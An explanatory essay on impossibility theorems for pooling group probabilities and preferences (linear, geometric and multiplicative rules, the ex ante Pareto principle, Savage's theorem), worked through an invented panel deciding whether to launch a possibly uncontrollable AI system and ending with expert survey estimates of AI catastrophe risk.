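# Impossibility theorems for combining probabilities and preferences, and group decisions about AI risk

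## Beliefs, values and verdicts in a group decision

The theory of group decisions under uncertainty is the study of how people can combine their separate opinions into a single decision when they don't know how it will turn out. Members of a group can disagree about facts, such as how likely a dam is to burst, and about values, such as how bad the flood would be and how much cheap electricity would make up for the danger. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked on the problem since the middle of the twentieth century, and many of their results are impossibility theorems. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule can meet all of a short list of requirements, each of which looks reasonable by itself.

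Groups making decisions about advanced AI tend to disagree about both probabilities and values. When a board or regulator must decide whether to accept a risk from a powerful AI system, its members will often have very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They may also disagree about whether a catastrophe would be so bad that almost no benefit could justify risking it.

### What a group can combine

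Such a group can combine its members' probabilities, their utilities, or only their verdicts.

Opinion pooling means merging several people's probabilities for the same events into one set of group probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) illustrates it with a panel of three climate experts who give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a rise in global temperature of more than one degree within twenty years. A plain average makes the panel's probability 0.5. If the panel trusted the first expert most and used weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it would be 0.42. The experts might want a consensus, where each adopts the group's probability as their own. Or they might want what Dietrich and List call a compromise, where they keep their own opinions and use the group's probability only when acting for the group, which is usually what a panel has to settle for when it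 must decide soon.

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is according to one person. Utilities are harder to combine than probabilities because different people's utilities have no common scale. Their scales can differ as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, in both the zero point and the size of a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two people who rank three holidays in the same order. One may love the top choice while the other considers it merely the least bad, and nobody could detect this difference from their preferences, even their preferences over gambles. Anyone who wants to average utilities across people therefore has to choose a common scale first, and that choice partly determines how much each person's gains and losses count.

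A verdict is a member's final judgement on which option to take, without the reasons. Verdicts are easier to collect than beliefs or values. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, the economist Philippe Mongin imagines an insurer who is considering selling a new kind of policy and can consult a panel of experts, but has little idea how to get probabilities from them. The insurer instead asks the experts to rank the possible versions of the policy and combines their rankings into one. A vote on whether to launch an AI system is a cruder version of the same procedure.

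### Expected utility and Savage's theorem

Probabilities and utilities come together in the notion of expected utility. To find the expected utility of an option, a person takes each possible outcome, multiplies its utility by its probability, and adds up the results:

*Expected utility = (probability of outcome 1 × utility of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × utility of outcome 2) + …*

On the orthodox theory of rational choice, one should prefer the option with the highest total.

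This recipe is useful only if the utilities can be measured. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to measure them from the risks a person would take. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until the traveller has no preference between the two options. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

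In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato contrast roulette with a horse race. Everyone at the roulette table uses the same given probabilities, while people betting on a horse race have to form their own. Most decisions are like the horse race in this respect, including the decision to launch an untried AI system.

The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with that case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In Savage's framework, states are possible ways the world might be, which the person cannot control, and outcomes are the good or bad things that may happen to the person. An act determines which outcome follows in each state. Savage set out conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among acts. For example, preferences must not run in circles. Another axiom, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, requires a person comparing two acts to ignore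 the states in which both lead to the same outcome.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet all the axioms, the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. He also proved that only one probability function fits those preferences, and only one utility function once its zero and unit are chosen. Someone who knew enough about what a person would choose could therefore work out what the person believes and, separately, what the person values. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails must think heads more likely.

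The theorem, however, requires preferences over every way of matching outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform. We can infer very little from a single preference for launching over not launching, because many combinations of belief and value would produce it.

Separating belief from value also requires assuming that an outcome is worth the same in whatever state it occurs. The standard counterexample is a bet on one's own death. Someone who turns it down may think death unlikely, or may have no use for the winnings. Mongin explains in the paper on the insurer's problem that without this assumption, a person's preferences no longer determine their probabilities.

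Not everyone accepts the axioms, either. In an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because the second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option. Philosophers still argue about whether these people are making a mistake. This dispute doesn't affect the next example, which assumes that both people satisfy Savage's axioms.

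### A panel of two

This example and its numbers are invented. A panel of two members, A and B, must decide whether to launch a powerful AI system or hold. They do not know whether the system is controllable.

| | System is controllable | System is not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch** | great benefit | catastrophe |
| **Hold** | status quo | status quo |

The columns describe the system rather than what happens to the world because Savage's theory works only if the states do not depend on the act. The system is already either controllable or not before the panel decides whether to launch it, but whether a catastrophe happens depends on that decision.

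Both members give the status quo a utility of 0 and the benefit a utility of 1. A thinks there is a 1% chance that the system is uncontrollable, and gives catastrophe a utility of −50. B puts the chance at 30% but gives catastrophe a utility of only −2, because B thinks most of the weight should go to people now alive, who will die of old age under the status quo.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe if the panel launches | 1% | 30% |
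| Utility of catastrophe | −50 | −2 |
| Expected utility of launching | 0.99 − 0.50 = **0.49** | 0.70 − 0.60 = **0.10** |
| Expected utility of holding | 0 | 0 |
| Highest risk the member would accept | 1/51 (about 2%) | 1/3 (about 33%) |

So both prefer to launch. The 0 and the 1 are only conventions, and the benefit may matter much more to one of them than to the other, so 0.49 and 0.10 don't show that A is five times as keen as B.

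The last row follows from the expected utility of launching. If catastrophe has a utility of −*L* and a probability of *p*, that expected utility is (1 − *p*) − *pL*, which is above zero only when *p* is less than 1/(1 + *L*). This limit is 1/51 for A, whose *L* is 50, and 1/3 for B, whose *L* is 2. As with the traveller and Bangkok, the limit and the utility are the same piece of information. Saying that A values catastrophe at −50 means that A would be indifferent between holding and launching at a risk of 1 in 51. Both members are close to their limits. At a risk of 2%, A would get 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02 and would want to hold. B would switch to holding at 34%.

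Values as far apart as these appear in the literature on AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), contains values close to B's. It compares AI development to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In its simplest model, people now alive have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. The choice is between launching at once, with some risk of killing everyone, and never launching. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97%. Bostrom also considers a far smaller gain, to 60 years instead of 40. If quality of life stays the same, the risk limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 1/3, the same as B's.

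In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) derives limits equal or very close to B's and A's from a single model. In the model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everybody. The highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. It is 35% if that value falls slowly, but only 1.9% if it falls fast, because people soon have most of what money can do for them. When Jones supposes that AI would also halve the death rate, the lower limit rises to 26.5%, because longer lives do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does.

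The formula above, run backwards, puts all these limits on the panel's scale.

| Model | Highest acceptable risk | Utility of catastrophe (status quo 0, benefit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years if AI goes well | 97% | −0.03 |
| Bostrom, 60 years if AI goes well | 33% | −2 |
| Jones, value of consumption falls slowly | 35% | −1.9 |
| Jones, value of consumption falls fast | 1.9% | −52 |
| Jones, falls fast, and AI halves the death rate | 26.5% | −2.8 |

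B is therefore rather timid by Bostrom's main calculation. That calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this stance is not necessarily correct but could be part of a more plausible one. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but concedes that many people feel otherwise and might want stricter limits. People can reason without error and still end up close to either A's or B's position, and more evidence about the system would not bring their values together.

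### The ex ante Pareto principle

If A and B both want to launch, the panel may seem to have nothing left to discuss. This thought rests on the ex ante Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto: if every member of a group prefers one uncertain option to another, the group must prefer it too. "Ex ante" means before the uncertainty is resolved. The weak form of the principle applies only when every member has a definite preference for the same option. The strong form also requires the group to prefer an option when at least one member prefers it and the rest are indifferent, and to be indifferent when every member is.

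An ex post version of the principle applies to outcomes, once the facts are known. A and B agree here too, since both rank the benefit above the status quo and the status quo above catastrophe. But this agreement does not help the panel choose, because it favours launching if the system is controllable and holding if it is not, and the panel does not know which is the case. Only the ex ante principle gives a decision, which is to launch.

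The principle is hard to resist, because if the panel held, it would be acting against the wishes of every member without doing so for any member's sake. Yet Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, suspects that much of its appeal comes from other ideas that are easily confused with it. One is the democratic idea that what the people unanimously decide should happen. But people can unanimously decide on something they don't unanimously prefer, as when voters all elect the same candidate although some of them, for tactical reasons, voted against their own favourite. Another is that a group should do what makes all its members better off. But people do not always prefer what is good for them. Some smokers, for example, would rather not quit.

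Mongin holds that a bare preference, even a unanimous one, gives an observer no reason to rank one option above another. The observer also has to look at why people have the preference, and in a choice under uncertainty the reasons are their probabilities and utilities. As the table above shows, A and B disagree on both.

The panel might also want to be as coherent as Savage's theory requires each of its members to be. It would then need its own probability and utility for catastrophe. If it took the plain average of A's and B's for each, it would hold, even though both members want to launch. Whether their agreement is reason enough for the panel to launch is a separate question that is still open.

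## Rules for pooling probabilities and the properties they cannot all have

To act as a single agent, the panel needs one probability that the system is uncontrollable. The plain average of A's 1% and B's 30% is 15.5%, but two other methods with serious defenders give 6.2% and 0.4%. If the panel also averages the two utilities for catastrophe, it gets −26. It should then launch only if the risk is below 1/27, or about 3.7%, which is true of the 0.4% estimate but not the other two.

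Theorists mostly compare pooling rules by listing properties, or axioms, that a good rule should have and working out which rules satisfy them. They do this because nobody can look up a group's true probability and check a rule against it. No rule that produces a single probability satisfies all the axioms, so much of the dispute is about which to give up.

### Three formulas

All the rules start from possible worlds, which are the same as Savage's states. Each world is described in as much detail as the group needs. An event is a set of worlds, so "rain" might contain a world with heavy rain and a world with light rain. The panel's problem in its simplest form has two worlds, controllable and uncontrollable.

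Under linear pooling, the group's probability of any event is a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

*Group probability of an event = w₁ × (member 1's probability) + w₂ × (member 2's probability) + …*

The weights are fixed, nonnegative numbers that add up to one. Equal weights give the panel its 15.5%. Giving one member all the weight makes that member a dictator, which means the group adopts that member's probabilities whatever the others think.

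Geometric pooling applies to worlds rather than events. The group raises each member's probability of a world to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales so that the worlds' probabilities add up to one:

*Group probability of a world = c × (member 1's probability)^w₁ × (member 2's probability)^w₂ × …*

Here *c* is the rescaling factor. With two equally weighted members, the powers are square roots, so A's and B's probabilities combine to √(0.01 × 0.30) = 0.055 for the uncontrollable world and √(0.99 × 0.70) = 0.832 for the controllable one. Dividing by their sum, 0.887, gives 6.2% for the uncontrollable world. This is closer to A's figure than the average is, because the rule works with ratios. B's odds of an uncontrollable system (3 to 7) are about 42 times A's (1 to 99). The pooled odds are 6.5 times A's, and B's are 6.5 times the pooled odds.

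In multiplicative pooling, the group multiplies the members' probabilities of each world without taking roots, usually includes a further fixed number for that world in the product, and rescales. The fixed number makes no difference if it is the same for every world. In that case, the panel compares 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 with 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693 and gets 0.4%, which is lower than either member's own estimate. Such a result is correct in some circumstances, even though it looks absurd.

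### One event at a time

Linear pooling satisfies eventwise independence, which means that the group's probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities of that event. Anyone can therefore trace the panel's probability of an event back to the probabilities A and B gave it.

Dietrich and List give several reasons for wanting this property. One is the democratic idea that a group's opinion on an issue should depend on its members' opinions on that issue. Another is convenience, since a panel can settle the probability of one event at a time. A third is that it prevents manipulation by whoever draws up the list of questions, who might otherwise change the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail.

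Unanimity preservation is even harder to object to. It requires that if all members have the same probabilities for everything, the group has those probabilities too.

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that only linear rules have both properties when there are more than two worlds. This is surprising, because eventwise independence seems to let the group use any function to turn the members' probabilities into its own, and a different function for each event.

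The proof relies on the fact that probabilities must add up. Suppose three worlds, X, Y and Z, cover all the possibilities. Let *a* be the list of the members' probabilities for X and *b* the list for Y, so that their probabilities for "X or Y" are *a* + *b*. By eventwise independence, there is a function *F* that turns *a* into the group's probability of X, a function *G* that turns *b* into its probability of Y, and a function *H* that turns *a* + *b* into its probability of "X or Y". The group's probabilities must also add up, so *H*(*a* + *b*) = *F*(*a*) + *G*(*b*).

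If every member is certain of X, the group must be too, so it must give Y probability zero. Hence *G*(0) = 0, and putting *b* = 0 into the equation shows that *H* and *F* are the same function. By the same argument *H* and *G* are the same, so *F*(*a* + *b*) = *F*(*a*) + *F*(*b*). The only functions that satisfy this equation and are never negative multiply each member's probability by a constant and add up the results. These constants are the weights of a linear pool. They can't be negative, and they add up to one because the group must be certain of anything that all its members are certain of.

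The argument doesn't apply when there are only two worlds, because it needs an "X or Y", so other rules can also satisfy eventwise independence. Geometric pooling is one of them, since its 6.2% depends only on the 1% and the 30%. It no longer satisfies eventwise independence once the panel adds a third world.

Suppose the panel distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe, a takeover by the system itself and misuse by people.

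| | Takeover | Misuse | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| **B** | 3% | 27% | 70% |

The theorem also rules out giving each expert more weight in their own field, which many groups would find natural. If the panel followed A on takeover, followed B on misuse and averaged the two on whether the system is controllable, its probabilities would be 0.9%, 27% and 84.5%, which add up to 112.4%.

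Eventwise independence is less attractive for artificial combinations of events. It seems odd to work out the chance of "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise" from the members' probabilities for that combination while ignoring what they think about each event. But Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, proved that for a large class of shorter lists of questions that leave out such combinations, eventwise independence and suitable unanimity requirements still lead to linear pooling.

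### Evidence before or after pooling

A group's probabilities have to change as evidence comes in. Suppose tests of the AI system can produce a warning sign, which has a probability of 0.4 if the system is uncontrollable and 0.1 if it is controllable. Both members see the sign. Bayes' rule, the standard method for learning from evidence, is to multiply the probability of each world by the probability of the evidence in that world and then rescale the results to sum to 1. This quadruples the odds that the system is uncontrollable. A's probability rises from 1% to 3.9%, and B's from 30% to 63.2%.

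The panel could pool the old probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to the result, or it could let A and B update separately and then pool. External Bayesianity requires that both orders give the same probabilities.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 42.3% | 33.5% |
| **Geometric** | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| **Multiplicative** | 1.7% | 6.5% |

Geometric pooling passes because its weights add up to one. Let *L* be the probability of the evidence in some world. Apart from rescaling, updating multiplies each member's probability of that world by *L*. Pooling then raises each *L* to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results, which gives a single *L*, as if the group had pooled first and then updated. Multiplicative pooling raises each *L* to the power of one, so if two members saw the same evidence, it counts the evidence twice.

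Linear pooling fails with other numbers too. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, credit the general result to Albert Madansky in 1964. For two members with fixed weights, the order of pooling and updating makes no difference only if one of them is a dictator, if they agree on how likely the event is given the evidence, or if they agree on how likely the evidence was. The last exception could be useful to a committee. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that linear pooling and updating can be done in either order at every stage if the group only ever learns facts whose probability its members agreed on beforehand. A and B don't meet this condition, because A thought the sign had a 10.3% chance of appearing and B thought 19%.

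The order matters partly because someone who holds a piece of evidence could release it before or after the pooling, whichever gives the answer they want. Another reason is financial, and Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) illustrate it in *Groupthink* with an imaginary company, Acme Corp, whose board averages its members' probabilities. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half reverses these figures. All the members consider the two ventures independent.

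A stockbroker offers the board a bet for $20,000 that returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member thinks the chance of this is 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,600, so the board accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails, so the bet will pay only if balloons succeed. The broker now offers, for $18,000, a bet that returns $37,000 if balloons fail. The members' average probability that balloons will fail is 1/2, so the board values the bet at $18,500 and accepts again. It has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether balloons succeed or fail. Had anvils succeeded, the broker would have offered a bet on balloons succeeding instead and made the same profit. The board would lose its money even if the broker had explained the plan in advance.

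Defenders of linear pooling can reply that, as Howard Raiffa showed in 1968, the order of pooling and updating stops mattering if the group changes the weights after each piece of evidence, in proportion to how probable each member had thought that evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew find this reasonable, because a member who expected what happened has earned some extra trust. After seeing the sign, the panel would change its equal weights to 35% for A and 65% for B. The weighted average of the updated probabilities would then be 42.3%, the same as from pooling first.

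The reply works, but the panel is then in effect pooling once, at the start, and applying Bayes' rule to the result from then on. Its probability therefore depends heavily on when it formed. If A and B had formed their panel a week after the sign appeared, they would have had no reason to start with unequal weights, and they would have reached 33.5% from the same evidence.

### What geometric pooling costs

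Geometric pooling also has a problem, which appears when the panel uses the table with two kinds of catastrophe. The geometric average is √(0.009 × 0.03) = 0.0164 for takeover and √(0.001 × 0.27) = 0.0164 for misuse, and it is still 0.832 for a controllable system. After rescaling, each kind of catastrophe has a probability of 1.9%, so the total is 3.8%, down from 6.2%, although neither member has changed their mind. With an averaged utility of −26, the panel would be within a tenth of a percentage point of launching.

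The total falls because A and B disagree about how the risk divides: A thinks it is nearly all takeover, and B thinks it is nearly all misuse. If both had thought it was nine-tenths takeover, the split would have made no difference. Splitting the good outcome has the opposite effect. Suppose the panel instead asks whether, if the system is controllable, its benefits will arrive within ten years, and A puts the chance at 90% and B at 10%. The pooled risk of catastrophe rises to 9.9%. So a chair who knows roughly where the members disagree can move the result a long way by choosing the list of worlds. Eventwise independence prevents this sort of manipulation.

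Splitting a possibility can even move the geometric pool away from a probability that everyone shares. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both think there is a 1/2 chance of no rain. One gives 1/6 to heavy rain and 1/3 to light rain, and the other reverses these figures. Their geometric pool for no rain is a little over 51%. Geometric pooling preserves unanimity between people who agree about everything, but not always unanimity about a single event. Linear pooling preserves both kinds of unanimity.

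The oldest complaint about the geometric rule is that a zero acts as a veto. If A gave an uncontrollable system a probability of zero, the pooled probability would also be zero, however high B's estimate was. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If A put the risk at one in a million, the linear pool would still be 15%, but the geometric pool would drop to 0.065%. An overconfident member can therefore dominate the result without being given extra weight.

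### Unanimity about a single event

Russell and colleagues proved that no rule that treats members alike and treats worlds alike can handle evidence as well as geometric pooling does and also respect unanimity about single events. Treating members alike means that the group's probabilities stay the same if two members swap opinions. Treating worlds alike means that the rule uses only the pattern of numbers and no outside information about what the worlds are. Their requirement on evidence is weaker than external Bayesianity because it covers only evidence that rules some worlds out.

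Here is the case they use.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| **Member 2** | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Both members give world 3 a probability of 2/7, so the group must as well. Swapping the members and also swapping worlds 1 and 2 leaves the table unchanged, so the group must give those two worlds the same probability, 5/14 each. Everyone then learns that world 1 is not the actual one. If the group updates its own probabilities, it gets 5/9 for world 2 and 4/9 for world 3. But one member now gives worlds 2 and 3 probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3. By the same symmetry, the group must give each world 1/2, which contradicts the 5/9 and 4/9 it got by updating.

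Russell and colleagues proved the same result for groups of two without assuming that the rule treats worlds alike. They also showed that only dictatorship satisfies both eventwise independence and their requirement on evidence.

In the Acme example, the geometric pool with equal weights gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, and the broker's first bet is worth only $18,500. The board turns it down, although every member wants to accept, and this saves the company from a certain loss later. The members all want the company to make money, so a group can have reason to overrule its members' unanimous preference even when their values are identical.

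Russell and colleagues also proved a positive result that resembles the theorem about linear pooling. If a rule passes their test on evidence, treats worlds alike, and never makes the group's probabilities jump when a member's change only slightly, it must be a weighted geometric rule. When a group learns that the actual world is one of two, all that remains of each member's opinion is the ratio of the probabilities they gave those two worlds, so the group's ratio must depend only on the members' ratios. The ratio between worlds A and C is also the ratio between A and B times the ratio between B and C. The only way to combine the members' ratios that respects this and avoids such jumps is to raise each to a fixed power and multiply the results. These powers are the weights, and they have to add up to one only if the rule must also preserve agreement about everything.

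More rules qualify without the requirement to treat worlds alike. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the rules that satisfy external Bayesianity and the conditions under which they are geometric. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions used in such work too technical to be compelling, and point out that weights that vary with the members' opinions in certain systematic ways would also qualify.

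### Independent events

Two events are statistically independent if learning that one has happened would not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. Statistical independence is unrelated to eventwise independence. It seems natural that if every member considers two events statistically independent, the group should too.

Linear pooling does not preserve independence between events. Suppose one expert gives each of two independent events a probability of 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.5. Their probabilities for both events happening are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. But their average probability for each event is 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.3 is only 0.09. The pooled probabilities therefore imply that the events tend to occur together, which neither expert believes. This is because if one event happened, the more worried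 expert would seem more likely to be right about the other. Wagner proved in 1984 that every rule with eventwise independence has this fault, apart from dictatorships and similar degenerate cases.

Geometric pooling preserves independence in this example, giving each event 0.25 and the pair 0.0625, which is the product. But this works only when there are at most four worlds. A die has six, and if it is fair, "even" and "a multiple of three" are independent. Suppose one person thinks the die is fair and a second thinks it favours 2 over 4, but they agree on the probability of "2 or 4" and of every other outcome. The two events are independent for the second person as well. But because the two people disagree about how to divide the probability of "2 or 4", its pooled probability shrinks, just as the pooled probability of catastrophe did, and the events are no longer independent. Christian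 Genest and Wagner showed in 1987 that all linear, geometric and multiplicative rules except dictatorships fail in the same way.

How much this matters is disputed. Elkin and Pettigrew think it matters a good deal, because a group that breaks the axiom can be certain to lose money. In their example, two people average their probabilities for a coin toss and for the weather, then sell four $1,000 bets, one on each combination of results. They collect $947.50 and must pay out $1,000. But they lose only if they price two of the bets from the pooled probability of the combination and the other two by multiplying the pooled probabilities of coin and weather. If they had used the pooled probabilities of the combinations for all four, the prices would have added up to $1,000. The loss comes from still treating the events as independent after adopting probabilities that make them dependent.

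The die example also suggests that some independence is a numerical coincidence that a group can lose without harm. Dietrich and List think a group should preserve independence only where it reflects how causes work. For a panel on AI risk, the independence of two safeguards might be causal in this way. Even if every engineer thinks the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, a linear pool can give a chance of joint failure well above the product of the pooled chances. The panel should then ask whether it suspects a common cause or has only averaged optimists with pessimists.

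### Shared and private information

None of these axioms takes account of where the members' probabilities came from. Dietrich and List argue that this can matter a great deal, and they contrast two extreme cases. In one, the members have exactly the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. In the other, they start from the same probabilities and each then learns something the others don't know.

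Unanimity preservation is undesirable when experts have private information. Suppose two experts each give an event a probability of 90%. If they have read the same reports, the group has no reason to depart from 90%. But suppose both began at 50% and each then did a separate experiment. To move an expert from 50% to 90%, an experiment must multiply the odds by nine. Two such experiments multiply the odds by 81, which raises the probability from 50% to about 99%. A group that stayed at 90% would be ignoring one of the experiments.

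Multiplicative pooling gets this right. Dietrich and List proved that multiplicative rules are the only ones that satisfy individualwise Bayesianity, which requires the pooled probabilities to be the same whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. The proof starts each member with a flat opinion, in which all worlds are equally likely, and treats the difference between that and the member's actual opinion as evidence that only this member has received. Adding each member's evidence multiplies the group's probabilities by that member's, so the group ends up with the product of them all.

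Suppose only A sees the warning sign and goes from 1% to 3.9%, while B stays at 30%. The multiplicative pool is 1.7%, the same as if the panel had pooled first and then learned of the sign. The geometric pool is 11.6%, whereas pooling first and then updating gives 20.8%, so geometric pooling gives A's evidence only half its weight. Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar example with a coin of unknown bias. One person sees 20 heads in 100 tosses, and another sees 80 heads in 200. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 150 tosses, instead of 100 in 300.

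The extra number for each world in the multiplicative formula now has a job to do. If the members began with the same probabilities, each member's current opinion contains that starting point, and multiplying the opinions counts it once per member. The group has to divide out the surplus. For the panel, everything depends on the starting point:

| Shared starting probability | Multiplicative pool of 1% and 30% |
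|---|---|
| 1% | 30% |
| 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

If both began at 1%, A has learned nothing that bears on the question and B has learned something alarming, so the panel should side with B. If both began at 30%, it should side with A. If both began at 50%, each has found reassuring evidence, so the panel should be less worried than either of them, and in that case 0.4% makes sense. But few people could say what they thought about an AI system before they knew anything specific about it, and Dietrich and List admit that their method requires a lot of information.

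Real groups fall between the extremes. Some members will have read the same papers, and their private information will often overlap or come from a common source. When it does, multiplying their probabilities overstates how much information they have. Dietrich and List conclude that no single rule fits every case.

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend geometric pooling for cases where people start with the same probabilities and each privately learns a fact that rules out some worlds. Each member gives the worlds they have ruled out a probability of zero, and geometric pooling makes the group's probability for those worlds zero too. Critics dislike this veto, but here it passes each member's fact on to the group. The geometric pool is exactly what a perfect Bayesian would believe after learning all the facts, while linear pooling gives this result only in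 trivial cases.

The panel could take advantage of this by making each of its worlds also specify whether the warning sign appeared. A would then assign probability zero to every world without the sign, and the geometric pool would be 20.8%, with nothing lost. But A and B would have to state a probability for every combination of sign and system. Elkin and Pettigrew remark about such schemes that it would be easier for the members to tell each other their evidence.

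### Which axiom to give up

The table compares the rules when there are more than two worlds and nobody is a dictator. The multiplicative column covers the simple version, without the extra number. The two rows on learning concern evidence that, like the warning sign, changes the odds without ruling anything out.

| | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity about everything | yes | yes | no |
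| Unanimity about a single event | yes | no | no |
| Eventwise independence | yes | no | no |
| External Bayesianity | no | yes | no |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | no | no | yes |
| Preserving independent events | no | no | no |

People who favour linear pooling give up external Bayesianity, or keep it by changing the weights. Dietrich and List think the rule is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of making good use of evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew view it more favourably because of a theorem about accuracy. Under the standard ways of scoring probabilities, if a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members', there are always others that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, the panel's geometric pool gives 1.9% for takeover and 1.9% for misuse, but under the most common score, the squared distance from the truth, both A and B would expect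 1.1% and 2.4% to be more accurate. An advisory panel might find it awkward to publish figures that all its members think the same change would improve. The theorem gives no reason to prefer equal weights, however, and it does not rule out 6.2% in the two-world version, which is a weighted average with 82% of the weight on A.

Linear pooling also has a weakness when an outsider uses it to learn from two experts. The outsider might want to adopt either expert's opinion after hearing only that expert, and the average of the two opinions after hearing both. Several researchers have shown that no coherent set of probabilities allows this if the outsider thinks the experts might disagree.

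Supporters of geometric pooling give up eventwise independence, and with it unanimity about single events, because they want the group to learn as a rational individual would. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich calls averaging's failure to do so "a death penalty for the averaging rule", at least for anyone who accepts Bayesian standards. Dietrich also argues that a group should meet those standards for private information. Hardly any information is shared in the strict sense, since two people who watch the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles. People who accept this argument, and who want the group to use evidence that only changes the odds, adopt multiplicative pooling and must give up unanimity preservation altogether.

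All three camps give up preserving the independence of events. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that a group could satisfy every axiom on their list by keeping the whole set of its members' probabilities, but it would then have no single probability to use in an expected-utility calculation.

A and B can narrow the choice of rule by sharing their evidence before they pool. They would then have no private information for a multiplicative rule to combine, so if they still disagreed, the choice would be between linear and geometric pooling. The panel would have to decide whether it is worse for the result to depend on when the evidence arrived, as it can with linear pooling, or on how someone divided up the possibilities, as it can with geometric pooling.

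## How the pooling rule changes estimates of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the risk from AI differ even more than A's 1% and B's 30%. When estimates differ this much, a group can change its answer several-fold by switching pooling rules, without anyone learning anything new.

### Recent surveys

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts called LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), along with members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. This time it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant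 in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it equals or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the median expert's answers:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from a panel of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff, and they disagree a good deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

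A median is itself a kind of pooling rule. It takes the middle answer and ignores how far away the others are, so it would stay the same if everyone above it doubled their estimate. A mean, which is what linear pooling with equal weights produces, would go up. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. (Most of these people work on such risks, so high estimates are no surprise.)

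The gap was wider in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which is now mainly of historical interest. The median probability that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. In both surveys the mean is higher because answers can be much further above a median of 5% or 25% than below it. The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

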